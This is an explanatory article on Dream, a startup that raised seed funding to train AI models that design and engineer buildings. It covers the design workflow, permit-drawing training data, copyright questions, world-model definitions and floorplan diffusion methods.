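# Dream: the $17 million seed round and the AI models for designing buildings

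## What Dream announced, and how a building is designed

Dream is a San Francisco startup that trains AI models to design and engineer buildings. On 29 October 2026 it came out of stealth, meaning it had been working without publicity, and announced $17 million in seed funding, which is money from an early sale of shares, usually before a company has much revenue. Dina (2026), in *Ex-Palantir founders raise $17M for Dream's AI building design models*, lists the investors as Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and three smaller firms: SV Angel, XYZ and Zigg Capital. Sunil (2026), in *Ex-Palantir executives launch Dream with $17 million*, adds that Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which normally means it negotiated the price and terms. Neither source gives a valuation.

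Dream sells to property developers and to the architecture, engineering and construction (AEC) industry. Its products, which it calls built world models, are AI models that it trains to represent how the parts of a building fit together, down to the route of a heating duct through a wall. The company wants them to replace AutoCAD and Revit, two Autodesk programs that architects and engineers use to draw buildings. Arjun Mathur, one of the two founders, complains that designers still draw everything "part by part on legacy software". Dream is starting with shops, offices and data centres, and has said that other kinds of 3D design could follow. It is a different company from the Israeli cybersecurity firm Dream, whose latest round Dina covered in *Dream raises $260m at $3bn, tripling its value in 16 months* (2026), and from Dream Labs, the San Francisco developer of robot-control models in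 Bipsiq's *Dream Labs Raises $90 Million in Seed Funding Led by B Capital* (2026).

### The founders and their investor

Mathur and Andy Elder were roommates at Stanford, where both studied computer science. Each then spent about a decade at Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large businesses. Many of the details come from TechCrunch's interview with the founders at the launch, which Sunil relays. Elder led Palantir's global product design team and, according to TechCrunch, ran product design for 800 people developing software for US defence and intelligence agencies. Mathur was a senior vice president on the commercial side and built the company's manufacturing and supply chain business. According to Dream's own recruiting material, he ran an organisation of 150 people and closed more than $1 billion in contracts.

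Mathur also helped launch Skywise, a data platform for the aviation industry and perhaps the work in either founder's career most similar to Dream's. When Airbus (2017) introduced it, Palantir was already working on Airbus's internal manufacturing, engineering and services operations, and Skywise extended the same kind of analysis to airlines and suppliers. It was still in use in February 2026, when Palantir counted more than 50,000 users. Mathur therefore has experience of combining scattered industrial records in one system and selling the result to a conservative industry. But neither founder's published biography includes any work as an architect or structural engineer, and someone else has to hold the professional licence that most building design requires.

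Andreessen Horowitz partner Kimberly Tan told TechCrunch that the firm first invested in Dream more than a year earlier, when the startup was still an idea. Tan (2024), in *Investing in Pantheon*, announced a stake in another AI startup for architecture and argued that architects get too little time for creative work. Tan, who knows the field but whose firm owns part of Dream, was impressed that the company does everything with its own models, an approach Tan had not seen elsewhere.

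### From houses to offices

Dream began with houses. Dream's *Founding Full Stack Engineer*, a job advertisement from August 2025, describes a company of five people with $3.5 million in funding that automates "residential architecture and construction planning". The new engineer would work on 3D visualisation, search and augmented reality, in which a phone or headset lays computer graphics over the camera's view. Augmented reality suits a homeowner standing in a kitchen better than a structural engineer working at a desk. CleraMap's *Dream*, an entry in a directory of startups, lists 2025 as the founding year and also describes the company as automating home design.

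The residential focus seems to have lasted well into 2026. A San Francisco company named Dream Technologies was recruiting engineers between October 2025 and June 2026, and it is probably the same firm, although neither name's pages mention the other. Built In's *Founding Lead Engineer*, an advertisement from June 2026, repeats most of the 2025 list of programming tools, down to the odd phrase "Python with Types", and the words "architecture and construction planning" as well. If the two are one company, its recruiting gives a rough history of the product:

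- In October 2025, Dream Technologies' *AI / ML Staff Engineer* called for models that infer room layouts, surfaces and the placement of objects from partial inputs.
- In June 2026, Built In's *Machine Learning Engineer* still called for models that generate layouts for renovations and homes, and Built In's *Dream Technologies*, a company profile, listed ten employees and put the business in home design.
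- Dream Technologies' *Full Stack Engineer*, online in the same month, had a wider scope: a 3D application for consumers that covered structural engineering as well as architecture, with pilot customers already trying the product.

Four months later, Dream's stated first market was commercial buildings. Dream may have decided this earlier than the dates suggest, because companies often leave old text on job boards. However, the only project Dream has reported completing from start to finish is a family home in Austin. The launch coverage gives no reason for the change.

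By moving from homes to offices and data centres, Dream has moved towards the part of design where engineering calculations matter more and an attractive layout matters less. Most US states apply a separate code to one- and two-family houses, and a builder can look up the size of an ordinary floor joist in its tables. An office falls under the general building code, and its owner will normally need drawings from licensed engineers. In a data centre, most of the difficulty comes from the power and cooling equipment.

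It is also unclear whether the $17 million includes the $3.5 million that Dream already had in August 2025, because neither Dina nor Sunil says. Dream has raised at least $20.5 million if the whole sum is new, but the new part is $13.5 million if the company added up everything since its founding. The timing Tan gives is consistent with the second reading. Andreessen Horowitz invested when Dream was only an idea, probably before it had five employees, so the firm's first cheque may well be part of the $3.5 million. A Form D, the notice that US companies usually file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a private sale of shares, could separate the two sums, but neither article cites one.

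### Brief, concept and developed design

How much of a designer's work Dream could take over depends on what that work involves. Architects divide it into stages, whose names vary by country and firm. The example here is a small two-storey office for an accountancy practice with 35 staff. Each storey measures 60 feet by 50 feet, for a total of 6,000 square feet.

The client and the architect first write a brief, which American architects call the program. It sets out the building's purpose and limits, such as 35 desks, four meeting rooms, a budget, and an opening date. A surveyor measures the plot, and the architect checks the local zoning rules on what can be built there, how tall it can be, and how close to the boundary. An error at this stage can stay hidden for a long time. *Anori Breaks New Ground*, which introduced a planning platform from Alphabet's experimental laboratory X, gives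 the example of a zoning conflict that surfaces six months into a project and sends everyone back to the beginning.

The architect then develops a concept, trying different arrangements, such as stairs in the middle or at one end and meeting rooms on the street or at the back. The client sees sketches, simple floor plans and perhaps a rendered image. The first cost estimate, also made at this stage, is little more than area multiplied by a rate. If recent offices in the town cost $400 a square foot, this 6,000-square-foot office would cost $2.4 million. Much of Dream's current use seems to be at this stage, since the founders say customers use the model to conceptualise designs and estimate overall costs.

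In developed design, the architect adds dimensions to the chosen sketch and decides the wall thicknesses, window sizes, materials and exact position of the stairs. The client receives scaled plans, elevations (flat views of each outside face) and sections (views of the building as if sliced through), with an outline of the materials.

The choice of software starts to matter at this stage. Basic CAD (computer-aided design) is drafting on a screen. On a CAD plan of the office, the wall between two meeting rooms is a pair of parallel lines, and the door in it is a gap with an arc. If the client wants one room two feet longer, the architect moves the lines on the plan, then has to find and correct the same wall on the section, the ceiling plan and the lighting plan. If the architect misses one, the contractor receives conflicting drawings.

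Building information modelling (BIM) replaces the separate drawings with one 3D model whose parts carry data. A wall is an object with a height, a material and a fire rating, and the plans and sections are views of the model. The architect moves the wall once, and every view updates, along with the table that lists the doors. The leading BIM program is Revit. According to a16z's *Every building you've ever been in was designed by software built in 1997*, a team set out to build Revit in 1997, Autodesk bought it in 2002 for $133 million, and it now has more than 95% of the market. a16z has invested in a would-be replacement, so the market share figure deserves some caution, but nobody disputes that Revit dominates among large firms.

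BIM keeps drawings consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. If an engineer enters a beam that is too small, the same undersized beam appears on every sheet. Dream evidently expected to work with BIM models from early on. Its August 2025 job advertisement listed experience with IFC, an open file format for exchanging BIM data between programs, as a plus.

### The engineers, and the space above the ceiling

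A structural engineer makes sure the office will stand up. The engineer starts with a soil report, adds up the weight of floors, people and furniture, allows for wind and (especially in California) earthquakes, and then chooses the columns, beams and foundations. The engineer records the design in structural drawings, with calculations to support them.

MEP stands for mechanical, electrical and plumbing, the systems that make a building usable. For the accountants' office, the mechanical engineer works out how much heat the sun, the staff and their computers add on a hot afternoon, then sizes the cooling unit and its ducts. The electrical engineer lays out the lighting, the sockets and the panel that feeds them. The plumbing engineer brings water to the toilets and takes waste away, and will want the toilets on the two floors stacked so the pipes can run straight down. Each produces drawings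 and equipment lists. On many projects these engineers work for separate firms. *Swedish startup automating mechanical, electrical, and plumbing design for commercial buildings* (Kahn, 2025) describes architects handing their designs to specialist consultants, whose work can take weeks.

By then the architect, the structural engineer and the MEP engineers have all been drawing parts for the same space, and making those parts fit together is called coordination. The architect usually leads it, often with the contractor on larger jobs, and it produces a list of conflicts and a corrected set of models. The typical conflict is a clash, where two parts occupy the same place, usually in the gap above the ceiling.

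If the office has 13 feet from one floor surface to the next and the client wants ceilings at 9 feet 6 inches, 42 inches are left for everything in between. The floor slab takes 6 inches, the steel beam under it takes 18, a duct passing below the beam takes 14, and the lights and ceiling grid take another 6. These add up to 44 inches, so the design is 2 inches over, even though each dimension was reasonable when its designer chose it.

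There are several possible solutions, most of which create work for someone. The mechanical engineer could flatten the duct from 14 inches deep and 20 wide to 10 deep and 28 wide. This saves four inches of depth and keeps the cross-section at 280 square inches, though the flatter shape resists the air more and may have to be wider still. The change solves the problem unless a sprinkler pipe is already in the space needed for the extra width. The structural engineer could choose a shallower, heavier beam, which costs more, or cut an opening in the beam for the duct, which requires a new calculation. The client could accept a lower ceiling. The architect could raise the upper floor, but then the stairs need more steps and the building may exceed the zoning height limit.

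BIM software automatically finds overlaps like these once the separate models are in one file. Deciding whose design should change is harder, because each fix can cause a new conflict elsewhere. Dream is referring to this work when it describes AI models that represent how parts of a building fit together, and a model that only draws convincing rooms would not help with it.

### From drawings to a building

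Once the parts fit, the architect and engineers prepare the construction documents, the detailed drawings and specifications that a contractor uses to price and construct the building. For the accountants' office, these could fill several dozen sheets, including the site plan, floor plans, structural framing, duct layouts, wiring, and large-scale details of awkward places such as the joint between a window and a wall. Tables list each door's size, lock and fire rating. A written specification covers what drawings show badly, such as the grade of concrete or how to test a pipe for leaks.

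Building design differs from picture-making because it requires this much exact and interdependent information. Dawn Capital's *Can AI rebuild the software behind the physical world*, an investor's essay on the field, argues that image generators produce "inspiration, not drawings", and that the industry needs editable 3D geometry and text documents as well as drawings. A fair amount of the work is dull. Axios (2026), reporting a $13 million seed round for a rival design tool called Illoca, gives reformatting model documentation for permits as an example of a task that AI might do for architects.

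Dream's largest claim concerns this stage. According to Dina, the company says its models produce drawings precise enough for a contractor to build from, which would make them construction documents. The founders told TechCrunch about a use much earlier in the process, producing early designs and cost estimates before most of the structural work, MEP design and coordination. These accounts can both be true if Dream's own staff take designs further than its customers do. The company has reportedly served on ten projects as architect of record, the firm legally responsible for the design documents. But a good concept from the software is weak evidence that it can coordinate everything that has to fit in the 42 inches above the ceiling.

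The architect then submits the construction documents, called a permit set, to the local building department. The department's examiners check them against the building code, a review called plan check, and send back written comments on problems such as a narrow exit door or a missing calculation. The architect and engineers correct the sheets, and the cycle repeats until the department issues a permit. Careful firms do their own review before submitting. Lanier, in a newsletter on technology for architects, describes this internal review as a bottleneck in which one person checks the drawing set against the code in sequence.

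TLV Partners' *Building Homes With AI*, which explains the firm's investment in another startup, calls the time between design and construction "messy", "fragmented" and the hardest part of a project to predict. Complaints that this process is slow come disproportionately from companies that sell a remedy or have invested in one, as X, TLV Partners and Andreessen Horowitz have. But the sequence they describe is real, and a late change to the accountants' meeting room can pass through four firms' drawings and then back to the building department.

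Once the permit is issued, the contractor starts building. Specialist subcontractors draw the steel connections and duct pieces in more detail for their workshops, and the architect and engineers check those drawings against the design. The contractor sends written questions when the documents are unclear or site conditions are unexpected, and the answers sometimes change the design. City inspectors visit at fixed points, for instance before the builders cover the wiring, and at the end the department certifies that the accountants may move in. Many departments keep the approved drawings on file. Dream says its training data covers more than 100 million square feet of buildings and came from such permit archives across the United States.

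## The permit drawings the models learn from

A permit set for the accountants' office would open with a cover sheet where the architect states the building's use and size, how long its structure can resist fire, and how many people each exit must serve. The sheets behind it are grouped, usually by profession, and each group leaves out different information.

| Sheets | What they record | What they usually lack |
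|---|---|---|
| Plans, sections and elevations | Room sizes, walls, stairs, heights between floors | Layouts that the client turned down, and why |
| Schedules (tables of parts) | Size, type and fire rating of doors and windows | Prices, and any substitutes the contractor installed |
| Structural sheets | Foundations, columns, beam sizes, assumed loads | The full calculations, which engineers often file separately |
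| MEP sheets | Duct and pipe sizes, equipment, circuits | The exact height of each duct and pipe |

Elder, whom Sunil quotes, says Dream's model understands what is inside the walls, including what the beams are made of and "how much weight they can support". An office building's structural sheets contain that kind of information. A label such as W14×90 beside a line identifies a steel section about 14 inches deep that weighs 90 pounds per foot, and the engineer's notes give the load that each floor must carry. The drawing set for a small house may contain far less.

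Ducts are harder to learn from permit drawings because on many mechanical plans the engineer draws a duct in roughly the right place, writes its size beside it and leaves the contractor to settle its height. The accountants' drawings could therefore pass plan check without anyone noticing that the space above the ceiling is 2 inches short. The sprinkler pipe that might block a wider duct may not appear at all, since sprinkler contractors often file their own drawings later. The contractor's coordination model is more likely to include precise positions, but building departments do not usually collect it. Permit drawings are therefore a weak source for learning how to route a duct through a wall, which is the example Dream uses to illustrate its models.

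The archive also omits most of what happens after approval. Suppose a plumber finds a foundation in the way of a waste pipe, and the architect agrees by email to move the toilets 18 inches. Unless the department asks for a revised sheet, the archive will still show the old position. If an upstairs meeting room overheats every summer, the tenants complain to the landlord, and nobody tells the building department. A model trained on these files can learn which arrangements professionals drew and officials accepted, but almost nothing about which ones worked.

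A drawing also doesn't contain the rules that produced its numbers. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could recover such rules from drawings of bridges and tunnels. Each model received a page with its CAD file, the rest of the drawing set and a new dimension, and had to produce the page for the changed design. The two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, got only 48% and 49% of the changed values right. In one task, lengthening a reinforcing bar required changes to other bars. GPT-6 Astra recalculated some of them, left one unchanged and got every total wrong. Copying the old page unchanged would have earned a higher overall page score than either model did. Dream might do better by training on thousands of drawing sets, but its models would still have to infer the rules from finished drawings.

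### How much 100 million square feet is

Dina describes the training data as "real, permitted US buildings", including offices, flats and family homes. "Permitted" means that a department approved the drawings, so some of the buildings may never have been built.

One hundred million square feet equals 50,000 homes of 2,000 square feet each, 2,000 offices of 50,000 square feet, or 100 data centres of a million square feet. Dream has not published the mix, so the number of buildings is unknown. There could be fewer designs than buildings, because a housebuilder who repeats one 2,000-square-foot house 200 times adds 400,000 square feet to the total but only one design for a model to learn from.

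In its 2018 Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), the US Energy Information Administration estimated that the country had 5.9 million commercial buildings with 97 billion square feet of floor space. Dream's data would be about 0.1% of that even if it included no housing, which CBECS leaves out. A sample that small can still be representative, just as a poll of a thousand voters can describe a country, because pollsters try to choose voters at random. But a company that collects drawings wherever they are easiest to get will end up with many buildings from a few cities.

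One well-known research dataset is nearly as large as Dream's by floor area, and another is far larger. RPLAN, released in 2019, has more than 80,000 floor plans of real homes in Asia. At an assumed 1,000 square feet per home, that is 80 million square feet. *FloorplanVLM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 2 million plans, built from more than 20 million on an interior design platform. At the same average size, the 2 million plans would cover 2 billion square feet, or 20 times Dream's figure.

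More detailed collections are smaller. FloorPlanCAD, a public dataset with labels on individual lines and arcs, has more than ten thousand drawings, according to Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei's *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026). Some researchers use artificial buildings instead of real ones. For the 3D dataset *SYNBUILD-3D* (2025), software generated floor plans to fit building outlines, in one case producing nine plans for the same outline.

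Most of these datasets contain only floor plans. An RPLAN entry has rooms, walls and doors, but no beams or ducts. If Dream has complete permit sets, in which the structural and mechanical sheets describe the same building as the floor plan, its data is richer than theirs, and measuring it in square feet understates its value. The number of complete sets with correctly matched sheets would be a much better measure, but Dream has not given that number.

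### From a sheet to a training example

Dream has not explained how it turns drawings into training data, but its job advertisements offer some hints. An advertisement for a *Lead AI / ML Staff Engineer* at Dream Technologies, probably the same company, says the job includes building datasets from "imperfect sources (LiDAR Scans, scraped construction docs)". LiDAR measures distances with a laser, so a scan captures a room as built and could fill in some of what the drawings miss. The advertisement also mentions hand-written rules, labelling tools and object detection, and a Built In advertisement for a machine learning engineer mentions labelling partners. These details suggest a mixture of automatic and manual work.

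A PDF exported from CAD or BIM software stores the exact end points of each line and usually stores labels as text. An older sheet may exist only as a scan, which is a grid of light and dark dots, so software has to trace the lines and recognise the letters.

Drafters put each line in a CAD file on a named layer, such as structure or dimensions, but even a perfect print omits the layer names. Zheng and colleagues asked AI models to rebuild CAD files from clean prints. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.2 out of 100 overall on single pages, but only 59.9 on the part of the score that required a line to be both in the right place and on the right layer. GLM-5.3-Flash scored highest on that part, with 70.8, though it drew less accurately. For a building model, the equivalent mistake would be to place the edge of a duct correctly but label it as a wall.

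#### Finding walls and symbols

People first digitised paper plans by tracing them on a screen or a tablet. The programs that followed looked for thick lines and often handled only horizontal and vertical walls, according to *Intelligent Detection of Mechanical, Electrical, and Plumbing (MEP) Metrics* (2026). Later systems used neural networks. *When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?* (2026) describes one called Raster-to-Vector, which detected the points where walls meet and then solved an optimisation problem to decide which to join.

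Liu and colleagues instead trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to write out the whole plan as structured text. The walls come first, each with its end points, thickness and curvature. Each door or window is listed under its wall, with a width and a position along it, so it cannot end up in the middle of a room. Each room is a list of the walls around it. Neighbouring rooms therefore share one wall, whereas older methods might produce two walls with a gap between them.

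This model scored 92.52% for external walls on a test set of complex plans. The measure is intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true shapes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. This accuracy is enough for studying layouts, but engineering needs finer measurements. The model works in units of 1/1,024 of the image's longer side. If the accountants' 60-foot plan filled the image, one unit would be 0.7 inches. For a 300-foot office, it would be 3.5 inches, so an error of one unit would exceed the 2-inch shortfall above the accountants' ceiling.

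The accuracy also depended on laborious preparation. Liu and colleagues had true coordinates for their plans, but the matching images were screenshots of unknown scale and position, so the labels did not line up with the pictures. Professional designers redrew 20,000 plans by hand, and software made new images of another 280,000 from the coordinates. If each hand-drawn plan took half an hour, the redrawing took 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Dream probably started from a worse position, because a scanned permit sheet comes with no coordinates.

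Artificial plans are an easier source of labels. *When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?* generates plans with software, so the correct answer for every image is known from the start, then randomly varies the drawing style and adds blemishes. Dream may do something similar, since Dream Technologies wanted its engineer to develop algorithms that synthesise room layouts.

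#### Reading the dimensions

Next the software has to calculate real sizes from the drawing. Suppose a line 15 inches long on the paper is labeled 60'-0". Sixty feet is 720 inches, and 720 divided by 15 is 48, so the scale is 1:48, or a quarter of an inch to the foot. If the software misreads the label as 50'-0", it gets 1:40, and every room on the sheet comes out too small.

Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei guard against this by calculating a scale from every dimension they can match to a line, then using the value on which the estimates agree, so one misread label has little effect. On 50 test drawings, the program's scale was always within 0.1% of the true one, or about 0.7 inches over 60 feet. When a sheet has no usable dimensions, the program assumes 1:100 and gives a warning.

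Their program then looks for structural parts. It found all the walls and diagonal braces in the test drawings, 92.2% of the columns and 88.6% of the beams, and it rarely reported a beam that was not there. On the most crowded sheets, which had up to 85 beams, the program would miss about ten at the average rate. These results are also flattering because the test drawings came from the researchers' own generator, which also produced the drawings used to refine the program. The test included no scans and no sheets by practising engineers, whose drafting habits vary from firm to firm.

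#### Matching the sheets and adding height

Dream can make little use of a framing plan until software connects it with the other sheets for the same building. The software has to match the small square at grid point B3 on the structural plan to the column in the corner of the accountants' meeting room, and look up the fire rating of door 104 in the schedule. When Zheng and colleagues had AI models rebuild sets of 5 to 14 pages, GPT-6 Astra reproduced 85.3% of the values that recur across pages. Its losses were small in sets of up to seven pages and large in sets of 11 or more. The accountants' permit set could run to several dozen pages.

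The last thing missing from a plan is height. Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei have the user enter the height of each storey, and their program then places columns between the floors and adds the beams. Where it cannot read a material or a beam size, it uses a default. In *Sketch2BIM* (2025), an AI model turns a hand-drawn plan into a list of walls, doors and windows, and a fixed script builds them in Revit, with a person overseeing the process. A permit set includes sections, which show the heights. Someone still has to mark the defaults clearly, or a model will learn the software's guesses as if they were an engineer's decisions.

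Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed. In *Evidence-gated multimodal parsing and vectorization of architectural floor plans*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their system on 11,534 plans of many kinds and got structured output from all of them, including 752,510 usable shapes, or about 65 per plan. This shows that the system can process an archive, but not how many of the shapes were right, and the researchers design the output for people to review.

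### Old codes and ordinary buildings

A permit is evidence that a design met the minimum rules when the department approved it. But the model building code that most US states adopt has a new edition every three years, so older drawings may show insulation, exits or earthquake details that a department would now reject.

Some outdated choices are less obvious. Suppose the lights in older offices used 1.5 watts per square foot, and LEDs now need 0.6. In the accountants' 6,000-square-foot office, the difference is 5,400 watts of heat, which takes about 1.5 tons of cooling capacity to remove. A model that copied equipment sizes from the older offices would oversize the cooling unit and ducts, and the ducts would take up more of the 42 inches above the ceiling.

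Mediocre designs are harder to remove than old ones because sheets have dates but no quality ratings. A model trained to imitate its examples tends to produce what is common among them. If most small offices in the archive have windowless meeting rooms, the model will keep producing them, even if occupants dislike them. Liu and colleagues faced a related problem because a random sample of their raw plans would have been mostly standard, repetitive layouts. They grouped similar plans, then took fewer from the big groups and more from the rare ones. In their final high-precision set, 42.7% of plans had features such as slanted or curved walls, up from 36.3% in the larger set. This gives a model more varied examples, but unusual plans can also be bad.

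Dream could label every drawing with its date, location and code edition, and have the model design to the current rules. A separate code check could catch an exit that no longer meets code, but not a gloomy meeting room. To detect the second problem, the company would need ratings from architects or information from the buildings' occupants. Some departments also keep examiners' comments alongside the corrected sheets, and a model could learn from these what a professional got wrong and how they fixed it. Dream has not said whether it uses any of this.

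### Copyright and access to plans

The architect or firm normally owns the copyright in a drawing unless a contract transfers it, and keeps that copyright after the drawing is filed and approved for a permit. In the Architectural Works Copyright Protection Act of 1990, Congress extended protection from drawings to the design of the building, including its overall form and the arrangement of its spaces. Copyright does not cover standard features, such as ordinary doors and windows, or engineering facts, such as the fact that a certain steel beam can span 30 feet.

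Even so, a company that copies whole sheets to extract such facts could face a copyright claim over the copies. Its main defence would be fair use, for which US courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. The company could also face a claim later if its model produced a building design too similar to one in the training data.

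Federal trial judges reached different results on AI training in three prominent cases in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge rejected fair use. Ross had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. It took the case to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.
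- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their sales. The judge added that AI developers would often lose if their models flooded the market with competing works.

Dream could argue that permit drawings are more functional than novels, which favours fair use, and that a design for one plot has little resale value. But Dream sells designs to developers who might otherwise hire the architects whose plans it used, which puts it closer to Ross than to a chatbot company that trained on novels. The Anthropic ruling also suggests a court would ask how Dream got its copies of the drawings.

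California, where some of Dream's projects are, restricts the copying of building plans. Section 19851 of the state's Health and Safety Code lets the public inspect a building department's official plans only on the department's premises. Copying them generally requires written permission from both the professional who signed them and the building's owner. The person asking must also sign a statement that the copy is only for the maintenance, operation and use of the building, and training an AI model is hard to fit into that description. The professional may not refuse unreasonably, but copying the plans of a thousand office buildings would still take 2,000 permissions, and more where engineers had signed their own sheets. Departments also don't have to keep plans for most houses of one or two storeys, so the archives may have gaps in the kind of building Dream began with.

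Texas, the other state where Dream has projects, is more open. Its Public Information Act gives people a general right to see government records, with exceptions that include some security details of critical infrastructure. The state attorney general has ruled that agencies must normally let people inspect copyrighted records but don't have to supply copies. Anyone who makes their own copy risks a copyright claim.

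Neither Dina nor Sunil reports which archives Dream used, or whether any architect, owner or city gave permission. The closest thing to an explanation is the phrase "scraped construction docs" in the recruiting material. Scraping usually means collecting files from websites automatically, and some cities post permit documents online, but the phrase does not establish where these files came from or on what terms. Dream could also have licensed drawings from developers or architecture firms. With a list of the sources and the terms for each, customers could judge how much of the training data Dream could keep using if an architect sued.

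## How an AI model can generate a building

Dream calls its approach "structural cognition". Sunil says this means a system that generates structurally precise designs and accounts for the plumbing, heating and ventilation inside them. Dream also trains the models itself, which impressed its investor, Tan. Dream has not said whether it trains them from scratch or adapts a model that another company gives away.

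Dream has disclosed the floor area and general origin of its training data, but not the models' architecture (the type of neural network and how its parts connect), their size, the file format they produce or any test results. Sunil writes that Dream builds physics and construction standards into its models. This might mean that the models learned patterns from permit drawings, that a separate program checks each design, or both.

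The founders claim that no other company has a world model that can design entire buildings instantly. Nobody outside Dream can check this without a timing and a sample design. The claim also covers only world models, so a company that designs buildings with another kind of model would not disprove it, however good its designs were. *DreamHouse*, by Yang, Dai and colleagues, is a public benchmark that measures how well AI models design buildings that could stand. It contains more than 26,000 timber-frame structures and ten automatic structural tests. Despite its name, the benchmark comes from Salesforce, and Dream has not published a score on it.

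### What counts as a world model

*Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) traces much of today's work on world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They proposed that an AI system should first learn a simulated version of its environment, then practise in it before acting in the real one. Researchers now use the term much more broadly, and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who founded the startup World Labs, calls it one of the "most overloaded" in AI.

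In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Li sorts world models by their output. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at. A simulator produces the state of a world, meaning its objects and their positions and properties, in a form that other software can use for calculations. A planner produces actions, such as a robot's next movement. Li lists architects among the users of simulators because they need accuracy as well as a convincing picture.

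Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the startup AMI Labs, defines a world model more narrowly. In his lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), LeCun describes a model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, then predicts the outcome. His list of what a world model should not be includes generative models and digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of real objects.

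Dream's models produce a static design, which is a state, so Li's simulator is the closest match, although Li also expects a simulator to get physics and movement right. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, makes a simpler division between understanding the world and predicting its future, and Dream's description fits only the first. To meet LeCun's definition, Dream's model would have to accept a change, such as removing a column, and predict which beams would then be overloaded. Elder's remark about how much weight the beams can support suggests something like this, but Dream has not shown that its model can do it.

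Mehdi Rais, who runs the startup Davis AI, thinks world models are the wrong tool for designing buildings. He told Dawn Capital that world models predict and simulate but do not generate plans under hard constraints, which are rules a design may never break. Davis AI is training discrete-diffusion models instead. These models work with categories, so a plan might be a grid of cells with labels such as "wall", "corridor" or "stair". During training, software scrambles or hides some labels and the model learns to restore them. Rais wants regulations and room adjacencies to shape the plan as the model generates it, so nobody has to filter out bad plans afterwards.

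A world model can help design a building without doing the planning itself. In LeCun's scheme, a search procedure proposes actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the search keeps the sequence that best achieves the goal within limits, which LeCun calls guardrails. For a building, an action could be moving a wall, and a guardrail could be a minimum corridor width.

I only partly agree with that reply in Dream's case, because LeCun's models are designed to ignore small details, and the 2 inches missing above the accountants' ceiling could easily be one of them. Ordinary geometry software would still have to enforce the exact limits. Rais's method has a similar weakness, because a model that has learned a rule will usually still break it occasionally, though less often, unless the program blocks forbidden choices at each step.

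### Diffusion models that move corners

The published methods are easier to compare using one small example, an office floor 20 metres long and 10 metres wide. The stair core fills one corner, from 0 to 4 metres along the length and halfway across the width, and has to stay there because the stairs continue to other floors. Toilets take up the rest of that end. The open office runs from 4 to 14 metres, and two meeting rooms of 30 square metres each fill the far end.

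The client then asks for bigger meeting rooms, so the architect wants to move the wall at 14 metres to 13. Each meeting room grows to 35 square metres, and the open office shrinks from 100 square metres to 90. The floor has five rectangular spaces, including the core. Each has four corners with two coordinates per corner, which makes 40 numbers. Moving the wall changes six of them from 14 to 13 and should leave the other 34 unchanged.

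Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove random noise. HouseDiffusion, which Shabani and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied the method to the corners of rooms. Its input is a graph, a list of rooms and doors that records which rooms connect, and its output is a floor plan in coordinates. To train such a model, software takes real plans, shifts their corners by random amounts and has a neural network estimate the shifts. The network improves by making this quantity smaller:

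L = E[ ‖ ε − f( √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, t, c ) ‖² ]

- x₀ is the list of true corner coordinates in a training plan.
- ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each coordinate.
- t is the noise step, and aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t rises, so later steps keep less of the original plan.
- c is the set of conditions, such as the graph of rooms.
- f is the neural network. It receives the noisy plan, the step and the conditions, and returns its estimate of ε.
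- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate.
- E is the average over many plans, steps and random draws, and L is the resulting error.

Suppose the software rescales the office so that 0 metres becomes −1 and 20 metres becomes 1. The wall at 14 metres is then at 0.4. If aₜ is 0.64 and the random number is 0.5, the noisy position is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, or 16.2 metres. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4 instead of 0.5, subtracting it puts the wall at 14.75 metres, 75 centimetres off. Near the end of the process, when aₜ is 0.9999, the same mistake moves the wall by only 1 centimetre.

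To generate a new plan, the program starts with corners at random positions and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. HouseDiffusion's network compares corners within one room or door, across the whole plan, and between rooms and doors that the graph connects. It also combines decimal coordinates with whole-number ones, which helps walls line up.

The original HouseDiffusion does not accept a building's outline, so a user cannot specify that the office measures 10 by 20 metres. *Boundary-Constrained Diffusion Models for Floorplan Generation* (2026) adds this option. The extended network takes the corners of the outline as input, makes one noise estimate with the outline and one without, and blends the two. The researchers also measured how diverse the generated plans were, because a model that follows its conditions too closely may return nearly the same plan every time.

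*GRE-Diff* (2026) builds both the outline and the constraints on rooms into the diffusion process, and lets a user edit part of a plan. Its researchers compared it with earlier methods by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image-recognition network to compare generated plans with real ones. Lower scores are better. *GRE-Diff* scored 4.36, a 33.4% improvement on HouseDiffusion's 6.55, but the comparison was uneven because only *GRE-Diff* received the outline. The improvement over GSDiff, a more recent method, was only 4.2%.

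FID is also a poor measure of whether an office works. A plan with a 2-centimetre gap between a wall and the stair core looks almost the same as a correct one. *GRE-Diff* reports that HouseDiffusion's plans can contain rooms that do not join up. *DPLAN* (2026), which reviews earlier layout methods, says that the output of Cons2Plan, a later diffusion model, often still needs to be checked against architectural constraints.

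A plain diffusion model can't easily move just the wall, because a second run starts from new random corners and can change all 40 numbers. One fix is to reset the 34 fixed numbers to their true values after every step, so that the model can only change the other six. The result is still a flat plan. A person or another program has to add the height and materials of the walls, and the plan doesn't describe the beams and ducts that Dream says its models understand.

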